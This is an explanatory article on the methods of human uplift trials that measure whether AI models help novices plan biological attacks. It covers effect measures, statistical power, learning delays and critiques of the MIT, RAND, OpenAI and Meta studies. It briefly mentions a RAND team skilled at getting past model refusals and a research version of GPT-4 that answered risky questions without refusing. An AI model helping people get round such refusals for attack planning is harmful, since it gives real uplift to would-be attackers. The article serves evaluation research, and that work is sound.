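# Participant inexperience and short time limits in human uplift trials of AI misuse

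## What a human uplift trial measures

A human uplift trial measures how access to an AI model changes what people can do. Researchers give one group a large language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) and a comparable group only the internet or other ordinary resources. Both groups attempt the same task, and researchers compare the results to estimate the uplift, which is the difference the model makes. The design comes from medicine, where researchers have long used randomized controlled trials to test drugs. Economists and education researchers now use it to study AI at work and in classrooms. In AI safety, the tasks stand in for steps towards misuse, such as planning an attack, working in a biology laboratory or breaking into a computer system.

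The word "uplift" implies an improvement, but access to a model can also leave performance unchanged or make it worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 rules for such trials, therefore recommends the neutral term "treatment effect". Most people in the field still say "uplift", so a trial can find negative uplift.

Developers and governments run these trials because cheaper tests leave a gap in the evidence. Several AI companies have safety policies that require stronger safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. To check a model against a threshold, a company can use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that the model answers without a human user. While models scored below human experts, a low score helped to rule the danger out. That stopped working in early 2025, when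 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a February 2026 post by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

A high score doesn't settle the matter the other way, however. A person who wants to use what the model knows has to ask the right question, notice when an answer is wrong, and then carry out the work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that biology benchmarks leave out hands-on skill, and also leave open whether a beginner can draw expert-level help out of a model at all. Getting a model to show the ability it has is called elicitation, and a test that gets less than the model can give suffers from under-elicitation. Red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for harmful output, doesn't fill the gap either. It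 can prove that a dangerous answer exists, but Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, note that it gives no stable basis for saying whether non-experts as a group do better with the model than without it. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

### The parts of a trial

Researchers cannot enrol actual terrorists or criminals, so they recruit stand-ins. For biology, Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, require participants to have passed at least one relevant college-level course but not to have completed a degree in the field. Hong and colleagues enrolled 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls a truly representative sample "probably impossible"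 for this kind of study. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn that a company that uses its own employees may end up with participants who are more technically sophisticated than many of the attackers it worries about.

Researchers then randomly assign participants to work with or without the model. For each participant, they would like to know Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is that person's result with the model and Y₀ is the same person's result without it. Nobody can attempt the same task for the first time twice, so one of the two results is always missing. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in talent, motivation and background, so the difference between their average results estimates the average of Y₁ − Y₀, though not its value for any individual. If participants chose for themselves, the keenest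 users of AI would take the model, and the comparison would mix the effect of their keenness with the effect of the model.

The groups are known as arms. Participants in the assisted arm have the model and usually the internet as well, while those in the control arm have only the internet or other ordinary resources. Keeping the control arm from using AI is harder than keeping a drug from the control arm of a drug trial, because anyone can open a chatbot at home. Hong and colleagues issued their own laptops and blocked language models on the machines and on the network. Ordinary web search now includes AI too, so some studies try to give the control arm the internet as it stood in 2023, as McCaslin and colleagues report. The result can also depend on whether researchers give the assisted arm one model or several, whether they keep the developer's safeguards, and whether they provide extra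 tools.

Trial designers need to consider motivation in both arms, because most threat scenarios involve a persistent attacker and a student on a flat hourly wage may not be as persistent. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a fair base rate with bonuses for reaching milestones, though bonuses also give the control arm a reason to cheat.

The time allowed varies widely. Hong and colleagues ran 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours for someone who attended every one. Gupta and colleagues gave participants one planning session, or two for those who came back to revise their plans with the model. Commercial schedules favour short trials because a company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, according to METR's post. Published accounts don't always include the time limit. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a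 set of interviews with 16 people who have run such studies, one practitioner complained that it is often unclear from a developer's report whether participants had a day or a week.

A trial's endpoint is the outcome that counts as success. In a planning trial, subject experts usually score written plans, ideally without knowing which arm produced them. In a laboratory or cyber trial, the endpoint can be a pass-or-fail task, with a harmless substitute for anything dangerous. Hong and colleagues chose completion of three core laboratory tasks as their endpoint and registered that choice publicly beforehand. A trial yields dozens of numbers, and without registration a researcher could wait for the results and then choose whichever endpoint suits them.

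In the last part, the comparison, researchers conventionally group participants by the arm they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did afterward. This intention-to-treat principle preserves the balance that randomization created, but it also means that someone who receives the model, types two questions and gives up still counts in full as an assisted participant. The trial therefore estimates the effect of *offering* the model to these people, which may be quite different from the effect of using it well.

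### Four ways to express the effect

Suppose that 200 people attempt a task, half of them with a model. The figures are invented.

| Arm | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Control | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The **risk difference** is the success rate in the assisted arm minus the success rate in the control arm. "Risk" is the medical term for the probability of an outcome, good or bad. If 30% of the assisted arm and 20% of the control arm succeed, the risk difference is 10 percentage points, which means ten more people succeed out of every hundred who try with assistance than out of every hundred who try without it.

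The **risk ratio** is the assisted group's success rate divided by the control group's. If those rates are 30% and 20%, assisted participants are 1.5 times as likely to succeed (30% ÷ 20%).

The **odds ratio** is the odds of success in the assisted arm divided by the odds in the control arm, where odds are successes divided by failures. Here the odds are 30/70 = 0.43 in the assisted arm and 20/80 = 0.25 in the control arm, so the odds ratio is 0.43 ÷ 0.25 = 1.71. Research papers report it because common statistical models produce it directly. It is always further from 1 than the risk ratio, and for a given risk ratio the gap widens as success becomes more common. If 3 and 2 people out of a hundred had succeeded, the risk ratio would still be 1.5 and the odds ratio would be 1.52. If 90 and 60 had succeeded, the odds ratio would be 6, even though assisted participants would still be only 1.5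 times as likely to succeed.

Those three cases share a risk ratio of 1.5, but their risk differences are 10, 1 and 30 percentage points. The risk difference is usually more useful for judging danger, because multiplying it by the number of people who might try gives the expected number of extra successes. A ratio can't be interpreted without a base rate. METR's post lists a measured baseline for unassisted beginners as one useful result of a trial, because experts had disagreed widely about that baseline.

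**Time saved** is the reduction in the time people need to finish. Comparing average finishing times between the arms would leave out everyone who never finished, so a common method counts each person who fails as having used the whole time limit. Suppose the limit is ten hours, 30% of the assisted arm succeed in an average of five hours, and 20% of the control arm succeed in an average of six. The averages over everybody are then 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.5 hours and 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.2 hours, so the time saved is 0.7 hours. Hong and colleagues used a measure of this kind. Where experts score plans instead, the effect is the difference in average points between the arms.

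All of these figures have margins of error, which tend to be wide in this field. For the table above, the 95% confidence interval on the risk difference runs from about −2 to +22 percentage points, so 200 people aren't enough to tell a helpful model from a useless one. Statistical power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For 80% power to detect a rise from 20% to 30%, a trial needs roughly 290 people in each arm. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had 110 participants in total. If a model produced that same rise, a trial of that size, split evenly, would still find no significant difference more than three times in four.

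### Two kinds of novice

Most of these trials set out to study "novices", which can mean two things. A domain novice has little or no training in the subject of the task, such as laboratory biology or offensive security. In a biology trial, a computing student who has never held a pipette is a domain novice, even if daily use has made them skilled with chatbots. An AI novice has had little practice with language models but may be a domain expert, like a virology professor who has tried a chatbot once or twice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* tells researchers to describe their participants on both dimensions and to measure both before randomization.

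Many definitions of inexperience cover either the subject or the use of AI, but not both. Gupta and colleagues set a minimum and maximum for coursework and equivalent experience in the subject, but no criterion for skill with AI. Hong and colleagues selected participants who were inexperienced in the laboratory, and addressed inexperience with AI by giving everyone a four-hour course on language models before randomization. Training both arms avoids a problem that McCaslin and colleagues describe, in which lessons given only to the assisted arm convey some subject knowledge and so inflate the difference between arms. Four hours may not be enough to make an AI novice a capable user, though some of the relevant skills are basic. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of participants who don't know that they can upload a picture of their experiment and ask what went wrong.

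Participants' inexperience with biology handicaps both arms of a trial, but inexperience with language models affects only the arm with access to one, so it directly reduces the measured uplift. A trial can therefore recruit the right biology novices and still understate how much the model would help them once they had learned to use it.

### The effect a trial estimates and the effect a decision needs

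*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating a result: in this population, on this task, assignment to this model changed this outcome by this amount, compared with this alternative, over this period. Any broader claim needs further evidence. A typical trial measures the average effect of one model on a particular group of volunteers within a particular number of hours.

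A threshold decision concerns a motivated user who may have months and will get better with the tool along the way, rather than the participants in a trial. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that studies blur the question a trial addresses, "how good are people at using AIs for this task right now?", with the one that matters to those who decide on safety, which is how well people would do a few years after release, with much more practice. We therefore need to know how much larger or smaller the effect is for a motivated user with months of practice than the average effect a trial measures in its participants before its deadline.

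Practice and time account for much of the possible gap, but averaging also matters. An average gain of ten successes in a hundred could mean that everybody became slightly more likely to succeed, or that a tenth of the participants gained a great deal and the rest gained nothing. Paskov and colleagues observe that policy decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour, in which case that tenth is the group that matters. Outside developers may also spend months building tools for the model that were unavailable to participants.

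The long-run effect may not be larger than the one a short trial measures, because months of practice also help people who have only the internet. If they catch up with the people who have a model, the difference between the arms shrinks. METR's post, whose author helped run the trial that Hong and colleagues describe, gives slow learning by participants as an important reason a trial might underestimate a model, but leaves open whether such trials underestimate or overestimate overall.

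If a trial underestimates a model's effect, the error can change the verdict when the result falls below a policy threshold, but not when it falls above. For example, a policy might require stronger safeguards once a model adds 15 percentage points to a beginner's chance of success. If a trial with unpractised participants and a tight deadline finds 20 points, and practice and time would have raised that figure, the true effect is also above the threshold. If the trial finds 10 points, the effect for a practised user might be 12, which is still below the threshold, or 25, which is well above it. An underestimate is a lower bound, so it can show that the effect exceeds a threshold but not that it stays below one. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state whether a benchmark can "rule in" a dangerous capability or "rule out" one. If the same distinction is applied to uplift trials, a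 short trial with AI novices is much better suited to ruling in a dangerous capability than to ruling one out.

The two kinds of error also have unequal consequences. If a developer wrongly places its model above the threshold, it pays for safeguards it didn't need, and the model refuses some scientists' legitimate questions. Wrongly placing the model below the threshold means releasing a dangerous model without the safeguards the developer's own policy requires. If the model runs only on the company's servers, the company can tighten the safeguards after a better trial, and METR argues in its post that a few months of raised risk may be tolerable in that case. But the company can't take back the model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run a copy, once it has published them.

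## How inexperience and deadlines change the measured effect

A simple mathematical model shows how a trial's result depends on how well participants use an AI tool and how long they have. Its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of any real AI system's effect.

Suppose people attempt a task that they either finish or don't. Control participants finish at a constant rate of *c* per hour. If *c* is 0.01, about 1% of the people still working finish in any given hour. Assisted participants don't yet know how to use the language model. They finish at the same rate *c* until they have spent *L* hours learning the tool, and at a higher rate *a* from then on. The probability of finishing by a deadline of *D* hours is:

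- Control arm: 1 − exp(−cD)
- Assisted arm: 1 − exp(−c·min(D, L) − a·max(0, D − L))

In the second formula, min(D, L) is the number of hours a participant spends learning before the deadline, and max(0, D − L) is the hours left after learning. Each formula multiplies hours by rates to get a total, and exp(−total) is the share of participants who haven't finished by the deadline.

Let *c* be 0.01, *a* be 0.03 and *L* be 4 hours. In a five-hour trial, the control arm's total is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, so 4.9% finish. The assisted arm's total is 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.03 = 0.07, so 6.8% finish, and the risk ratio is 1.39. If the assisted participants had known the tool from the start, their total would have been 0.15, 13.9% would have finished, and the risk ratio would have been 2.86. The AI triples the speed of someone who can use it, but assisted participants in the five-hour trial are only 39% more likely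 to finish. A trial of four hours or less would show no difference on average, however many people took part.

Statisticians who plan cancer trials use the same kind of model, because immunotherapy drugs need time to activate the immune system. *Sample Size Recalculation in Adaptive Group Sequential Study Designs* assumes that events occur at the same constant rate in both arms until a certain time, and at different constant rates afterward. *Impact of a non-constant baseline hazard on detection of time-dependent treatment effects* simulated trials with up to 50 months of follow-up. When the drug took ten months to start working and events came at a constant rate, 65% of events happened before it had any effect. Similarly, 67% of all successes in the invented five-hour trial come in the first four hours, when the arms don't differ. *A change point-based analysis procedure for improving the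 success rate of decision-making* warns that when a drug's effect is delayed, looking at the results early can lead researchers to the wrong decision about continuing the trial.

### The deadline and the measure

The table extends the example to longer deadlines. Its last row uses 156 hours, the total session time in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial.

| Deadline | Control | Assisted | Risk ratio | Risk difference | Odds ratio | Time saved |
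|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 4.9% | 6.8% | 1.39 | 1.9 points | 1.4 | 0.01 hours |
| 40 hours | 33% | 67% | 2.04 | 34 points | 4.2 | 7.9 hours |
| 156 hours | 79% | 99% | 1.25 | 20 points | 26 | 43 hours |

The risk ratio rises to a peak of 2.24 at about 19 hours and then falls. Before the peak, the time spent learning reduces the ratio. Later, the ratio falls because most assisted participants have already finished, while more of the control arm continues to finish. The risk difference peaks later, at 37 percentage points after about 59 hours, while the odds ratio and the time saved keep growing.

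The risk ratio would fall with time even if nobody had to learn anything. *Population attributable fraction*, a paper on estimating deaths from a health risk, gives the risk ratio in that case as (1 − exp(−hλ)) / (1 − exp(−λ)), where λ is the comparison group's rate over the whole period and *h* is how many times higher the other group's rate is. The risk ratio is close to *h* only while events are rare. In the invented example, *h* is 3, and the risk ratio for practised users falls from 2.86 at five hours to 2.12 at 40 hours and 1.25 at 156 hours.

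A short trial can therefore overstate or understate the effect, depending on the measure and on how long a real attacker would have. If the attacker has 40 hours, the five-hour trial understates the effect on every measure in the table. If the attacker has 156 hours, the same trial overstates the risk ratio (1.39 against 1.25), even though its participants had barely learned the tool, but understates the risk difference (1.9 percentage points against 20). For an attacker who expects to be caught soon, the time saved may matter more than the chance of eventually succeeding.

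The control arm catches up only if everyone would eventually finish without AI, which may not be true. *Statistical issues and challenges in immuno-oncology* describes a similar problem in cancer trials, where some patients will never have the event that researchers are counting. Suppose half the population could never do the task alone but could do it at rate *a* after learning the tool. The risk ratio would then be about 2 at five hours, 4 at 40 hours and 2.5 at 156 hours, and it would settle at 2 instead of 1. The long-run effect therefore depends on whether AI speeds up work that people would have finished anyway or lets them do work they could never have done alone. A short trial can't easily distinguish the two, because people who need more time and people who would never succeed both count as failures at the deadline.

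### Slow learning and weak prompting

In the model so far, people use the tool perfectly once they have learned it. Many users may never reach that skill level. They might ask vague questions, accept a first answer without follow-up, or leave out details the AI needs. Suppose such a user has no learning delay but gets only half of the extra speed, finishing at a rate of 0.02 per hour instead of 0.03. At five hours, the risk ratio is 1.95, compared with 2.86 for a fully skilled user.

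Extra time makes up for a learning delay much better than it makes up for weak prompting. At 40 hours, the risk ratio is 2.12 for a fully skilled user, 2.04 for someone who lost four hours to learning, and 1.67 for someone who prompts weakly throughout. A longer trial helps the weak prompter only if they improve during it, which extra hours alone don't guarantee. In a five-hour trial with both problems, the risk ratio is only 1.19.

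A short course before the trial might remove most of the learning delay but do less to improve weak prompting, if good prompting takes weeks of practice.

### Tasks with several steps

Many tasks in uplift trials consist of steps that people must complete in order. If participants don't have time for all the steps, almost nobody in either arm finishes, and the trial can't show a difference between the arms. Researchers call this a floor effect.

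Suppose the task has three equal steps and nobody needs time to learn the tool. Control participants complete each step at a rate of 0.03 per hour, and assisted participants at 0.09. The average time for the whole task is the same as before, about 100 hours without AI and 33 hours with it. The table shows the results.

| Outcome | Control | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| First step done by 5 hours | 14% | 36% |
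| All three steps done by 5 hours | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| All three steps done by 40 hours | 12% | 70% |

With 100 people in each arm, researchers who counted only finished tasks at five hours would expect about one success in the assisted arm and none in the control arm. In roughly a third of such trials, nobody would finish. The underlying risk ratio is above 20, but no trial of that size could measure it. If the researchers counted people who completed the first step, they would expect 36 in the assisted arm and 14 in the control arm, and the trial would very probably detect that difference.

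Low completion is also a problem in practice. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2% of assisted participants and 6.6% of control participants completed the core tasks, which left the trial with about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2.

Counting completed steps is a good way to get information from a trial with a floor effect, but progress on early steps doesn't guarantee that people will finish. An AI might help with reading and planning but help little with a later step that needs manual skill. Assisted participants would then reach that step sooner and get stuck there. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends checking for floor effects in a pilot. The same check can find ceiling effects, in which a task is so easy that almost everyone succeeds without help.

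### Bias and imprecision

A trial can miss a real effect because its estimate is biased or because it is imprecise. Over many repetitions of a trial, bias is the gap between the average result and the true value, and imprecision is the scatter of the results around their average. A larger sample reduces the scatter but not the bias.

In the one-step example, a practised user gains 9.1 percentage points at five hours. If that is the true value, the average estimate from a trial with unpractised participants would be too low, at 1.9 points. With 100 people in each arm, the trial's 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −5 to +8 points. With 100,000, the interval would narrow to between 1.7 and 2.1 points, but the estimate would be just as far from 9.1. A trial with 30 practised users in each arm would be right on average, but its interval would run from about −6 to +24 points.

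Bias that shrinks the measured effect can also make a trial less likely to detect it. The five-hour trial would need about 160 participants per arm for 80% power if they were practised users, and about 2,400 if they were not.

Small trials also tend to exaggerate the effect when they find a significant one, as *Principles and Guidelines* describes. With 30 people in each arm, the assisted arm needs at least six more successes than the control arm for a standard test (Fisher's exact test, two-sided) to give a significant result. That is a gap of 20 percentage points, more than double the true effect of 9.1. If journals and developers published only the significant results, readers would overestimate the effect.

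People often misread non-significant results. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten journals. They estimate that 76% to 85% of articles discussing a non-significant finding treated it as a sign of no effect, and that only 4% to 8% explicitly raised the possibility that the study had missed one. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* explains that the p-value alone can't show whether a non-significant result comes from a true absence of effect, a real effect that the study was too weak to detect, or ambiguous data.

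Inexperience or a short deadline may have hidden an effect in a trial, but a non-significant result isn't evidence that this happened, and readers who worry about AI misuse can mistake it for such evidence. A small trial of highly skilled users with plenty of time would often be non-significant too. To find out whether inexperience lowered a result, researchers have to compare people with different amounts of practice, or follow the same people as they improve.

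The confidence interval shows how large an effect the trial can exclude. If a policy's threshold is a gain of 15 percentage points, an interval from −5 to +8 is good evidence that the gain is below the threshold for people like the trial's participants working the same number of hours. It is not good evidence of this for practised users with more time.

### Evidence from surgery

Surgeons have dealt with this problem for decades, because trials of new operations often begin while the surgeons are still learning them. *The challenges faced in the design, conduct and analysis* describes a trial that compared two operations for stomach cancer and found more complications with the newer one, D2. Critics objected that the comparison was unfair because the surgeons were still learning D2.

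A later trial, ROLARR, measured how much experience mattered. It compared robotic surgery for rectal cancer with standard keyhole surgery in 471 patients. The outcome was whether the surgeon had to switch to open surgery, so an odds ratio below 1 favours the robot. Before joining, each surgeon had to have done at least 30 operations across the two methods, including at least ten with each.

*Exploring and adjusting for potential learning effects in ROLARR* (Corrigan, Marshall and colleagues, 2018) reports an odds ratio of 0.61 from the main analysis (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 1.21), which is compatible with both a large benefit and a modest harm. The paper then adjusts for how many operations each surgeon had done and estimates the odds ratio at different levels of robotic experience. The figures below are for a surgeon with a typical amount of keyhole experience.

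| Previous robotic operations | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.43 to 2.17 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.27 to 1.18 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.08 to 0.84 |

The robot appeared to make almost no difference for surgeons who had done 30 robotic operations and a large difference for those who had done 100. Robotic experience had no clear effect on the results of keyhole surgery, so inexperience weakened only the robotic group's results, just as inexperience with AI would weaken only the AI group's results in an uplift trial. ROLARR's estimates were also imprecise, because only 47 patients had to switch to open surgery. The estimates for experience need particular caution because experience was not randomized, and the most experienced surgeons may have differed in other ways, such as natural ability or the hospital they worked in.

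Surgical researchers also disagree about whose experience a trial should reflect, and people who run uplift trials face the same choice. *Surgical trial design for incorporating the effects of learning* describes an experts-only design, which assumes that every surgeon has stopped improving, and a pragmatic design, which aims for a representative mix of experience. The two designs can give different answers even when researchers carry out both perfectly.

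### When inexperience does not lower the result

Inexperience with AI lowers a trial's result only if the AI can help with the task, getting that help takes skill, and the participants lack skill that the real users of concern would have. The control arm also must not improve enough over the same period to cancel the gain.

Using the AI may take no skill. If a beginner can paste in the task and follow the instructions that come back, *L* is zero and they get the full benefit immediately. Inexperience also doesn't reduce the benefit if the AI can't help with the step that holds people up, because practice wouldn't make it any more useful for that step.

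Practice may improve something other than the outcome researchers measure. *Investigating the presence of surgical learning in the Timing of Primary Surgery* studied 26 surgeons who repaired cleft palates in 521 infants. Two of the surgeons had never used the technique before, and they got faster over about their first 30 operations. But the rate of fistulas, holes that remain or reopen after the repair, stayed stable regardless of experience. Two surgeons are too few to establish that practice with a method generally improves speed but not results.

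Practice can also make users less careful. A new user may check the AI's answers out of distrust, then stop checking after seeing many good ones and lose days to a bad one. *Principles and Guidelines* lists over-reliance and loss of skill among the harms that researchers should look for, and notes that they may appear only after sustained use. It also warns that participants may work harder at first because a tool is new to them. A short trial would then measure people when they are most careful and enthusiastic, and its result could be higher than the long-run effect.

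Finally, people in the control arm may also improve with practice, as they find better websites and learn from their failures. Suppose that in the one-step example their rate doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 after 20 hours, while assisted participants gain nothing extra from this kind of practice because they already rely on the AI instead. The risk ratio then falls from 2.24 at 20 hours to 1.49 at 40 hours. If the control arm had learned nothing, the ratio at 40 hours would have been 2.04. A 20-hour trial would therefore overstate the risk ratio for someone with 40 hours, even though its assisted participants started as complete beginners with AI.

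## The first attack-planning trials, 2023 and 2024

In 2023 and early 2024, researchers at MIT, the RAND Corporation (a US policy research institute) and OpenAI published the first studies of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. The studies tested GPT-4 and other models available in 2023, so their results reveal little about current AI. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that models had improved substantially since May 2024 on tests of biological weapons expertise. By June 2025, OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to be classified as high-risk for biology under its own safety policy (Fortune, 2025). Developers have since run planning trials with newer models, and other researchers have given beginners more time. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, ten people from non-science backgrounds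 worked on biology questions over two months.

The early studies are still relevant to the effect of practice because RAND and OpenAI both compared participants with different amounts of experience using language models. The argument that a model carries little risk because a trial found no significant uplift also began with these studies, and developers still use it.

### The MIT classroom exercise

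*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-hour exercise in an MIT course. Students and instructors without graduate training in science formed three groups of three or four. They had heard experts discuss biological risks but had no technical background in the life sciences. Each group shared one computer with access to several chatbots, including GPT-4, which was limited to 25 questions. Members could also use search engines on their own devices. The paper gives no measure of participants' previous chatbot use.

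The groups tested whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. They reported that the chatbots had named possible pathogens and described how to obtain them. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic pathogens widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them.

The exercise had no scoring and no control group, so, like red-teaming, it couldn't measure uplift. A group with only a search engine might have found the same material in the same hour. The students ran out of time before they could ask for help with a laboratory procedure, so a longer session would probably have produced more answers, but there would still have been no control group to compare them with.

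Soice and colleagues acknowledge much of this, describing their study as a qualitative classroom exercise without preregistration or detailed records. They also write that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, though they attribute this mostly to limited public knowledge of which pathogens would cause one.

### RAND's red-team study

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, added a control arm. They recruited 45 researchers to play attackers in 15 teams of three. The main comparison used 12 of these teams, with three assigned to each of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed language models. The suggested mix for a team was a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone with experience of language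 models, so most teams had some experience of both biology and language models. Every team received a two-page introduction to using an AI assistant.

The teams had seven weeks to write an attack plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it. Four biology experts and four security experts then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and submitted final scores. A plan's viability score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores (the square root of their product). Because an attack needs both parts to work, a plan with a 5 and a 1 scored 2.2 rather than the ordinary average of 3.

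Plans from the internet-only teams averaged 3.52, and plans from teams with a model averaged 3.30. The difference of −0.22 was not significant (p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues give no confidence interval, but the published team scores imply a 95% interval from about −1.2 to +0.8 points. Teams with one model scored 0.12 points above the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored 0.56 below, but neither difference was significant.

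Mouton and colleagues write that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point. But that is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have been statistically significant, so if the models had truly added 1.0 point, a trial of this size would have missed it about half the time.

Some of the researchers' explanations for the result are unrelated to what the models knew. The participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers. One model refused so many detailed questions that its teams went back to searching the web, and one of those teams said that doing so "just saves time". Teams with the other model spent time checking its answers. The study also covered only planning and only models with safeguards.

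### Teams with more and less AI experience

The other three teams worked on the third scenario. Two "crimson" teams had operational experience but little experience with biology or language models. The "black" team was highly experienced with language models, including at getting past their refusals, but lacked biological or operational experience. RAND added the black team after seeing the main teams struggle to get useful help.

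| Teams in the third scenario | Experience with language models | Internet only | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main teams | One experienced member suggested | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Crimson teams | Little | none | 2.12 | 1.25 |
| Black team | High | none | none | 5.24 |

The crimson teams' plans ranked lowest and third-lowest of all 15, and the black team's plan ranked highest. The most experienced team scored four points more than the least experienced team using the same model. If AI experience caused that gap, it affected scores far more than access to a model did.

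Judging by the chat logs, the black team's score had a different cause. Mouton and colleagues attribute its biology score to diligent reading of the scientific literature, and they report that its members didn't rely on the model for the central tactics of their plan either. The team also started and finished late, so only four experts scored its plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Subtracting half a point would still leave the black team at 4.7, well above every other team in that scenario.

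No crimson or black team worked with the internet alone, so the study can't separate the effect of skill with AI from that of skill at planning, or show whether the model helped experienced people more than inexperienced ones. RAND's figures give only the final scores, from one or two teams of each kind.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's makeup affected its score more than access to a model did, and Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, considered this a valuable lesson of the study. It is also a reason to distrust the main comparison, because if teams differ by several points depending on who is on them, a trial with 12 teams is very unlikely to detect a half-point gain from a model.

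### OpenAI's study of experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with individuals instead of teams. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each group, 25 people had GPT-4 and the internet, and 25 had only the internet. Participants answered five written research questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Graders scored each answer out of 10 without knowing which arm it came from.

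Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 points. OpenAI found no evidence that the model saved time. None of the differences was significant after correction for multiple tests, and the text gives no confidence intervals for them.

OpenAI did more than RAND to prepare participants to use the model. It trained all of them in useful ways to ask questions and in common failures, such as invented facts, and let them try the models and ask staff questions. The experts also received a research version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions without refusing, while the students used the standard version and lost time to its refusals. Neither version could browse the web or run data analysis, and OpenAI thought these tools might have made the model noticeably more useful. OpenAI also acknowledges that the results may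 understate the model's strength because some people in the assisted arms never used it.

About half of the students used language models every day, while very few of the experts did. OpenAI found no effect of previous use on accuracy, but the groups were too small to be sure. The experts gained more from GPT-4 than the students did, despite having less practice. But they also knew far more biology and had the version that didn't refuse, so this doesn't show that practice is unimportant.

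Giving participants more than five hours for the same questions would probably have changed little. Only two of the 100 participants failed to finish, and the median time was about three hours in both groups. OpenAI lists the time limit as a weakness because real attackers are unlikely to face one, but the small size of the tasks was a bigger restriction. Each task took 20 to 30 minutes, which gave people little reason to return to the model repeatedly, test its answers and correct their approach, as they might over weeks on a real project.

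The correction for multiple tests attracted the most criticism. Running many tests produces some significant differences by chance, so the Bonferroni correction divides the usual significance threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI measured five outcomes on five tasks in two groups of participants. If the correction covered all 50 combinations, the threshold would fall from 0.05 to 0.001. With 25 people per arm, the effect needed for 80% power would then rise from about 0.7 to about 1.2 standard deviations. OpenAI reported in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if tested alone, without the correction.

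Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argues that OpenAI shouldn't have used the correction, because the study had one obvious question, which was whether a language model makes people more accurate. This is a good objection, although OpenAI's post lists five outcomes without naming a main one. OpenAI itself writes that missing a real danger may be much worse than a false alarm, and a strict correction makes such misses more likely.

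Marcus also points out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen only one time in 32 if each task were a coin flip. This argument is weaker because the same 50 people did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to contain better biologists, it would tend to score higher on every task.

### From "no significant uplift" to "little risk"

Mouton and colleagues warn that their results "could not disprove the existence of risk". The abstract that RAND published with the study is less careful, and states that existing models "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack". Meta reasoned similarly when it released Llama 3, a model whose weights anyone can download. In the trial described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious biological or chemical attack, with or without the model. Meta found no significant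 uplift and, after consulting weapons specialists, judged that the release carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely. The same reasoning appeared in November 2026, when the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used a trial in which 17 of 20 participants scored zero to conclude that neither of two models gave novices material uplift.

Both of the larger early studies had samples too small for a non-significant result to show that there was no effect. RAND's interval includes a gain of 0.8 points, nearly a quarter of the control teams' average score. OpenAI's results are better evidence for a modest gain among experts than for no gain. Marcus highlights one task on which four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a score of 8, OpenAI's level for increased concern, compared with one of 25 without it. He describes the experts with GPT-4 as four times more likely to succeed. The difference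 in success rates is 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly −6 to +31, so GPT-4 could have slightly reduced success or greatly increased it. This was also one of ten such comparisons, and Marcus chose it after seeing the results.

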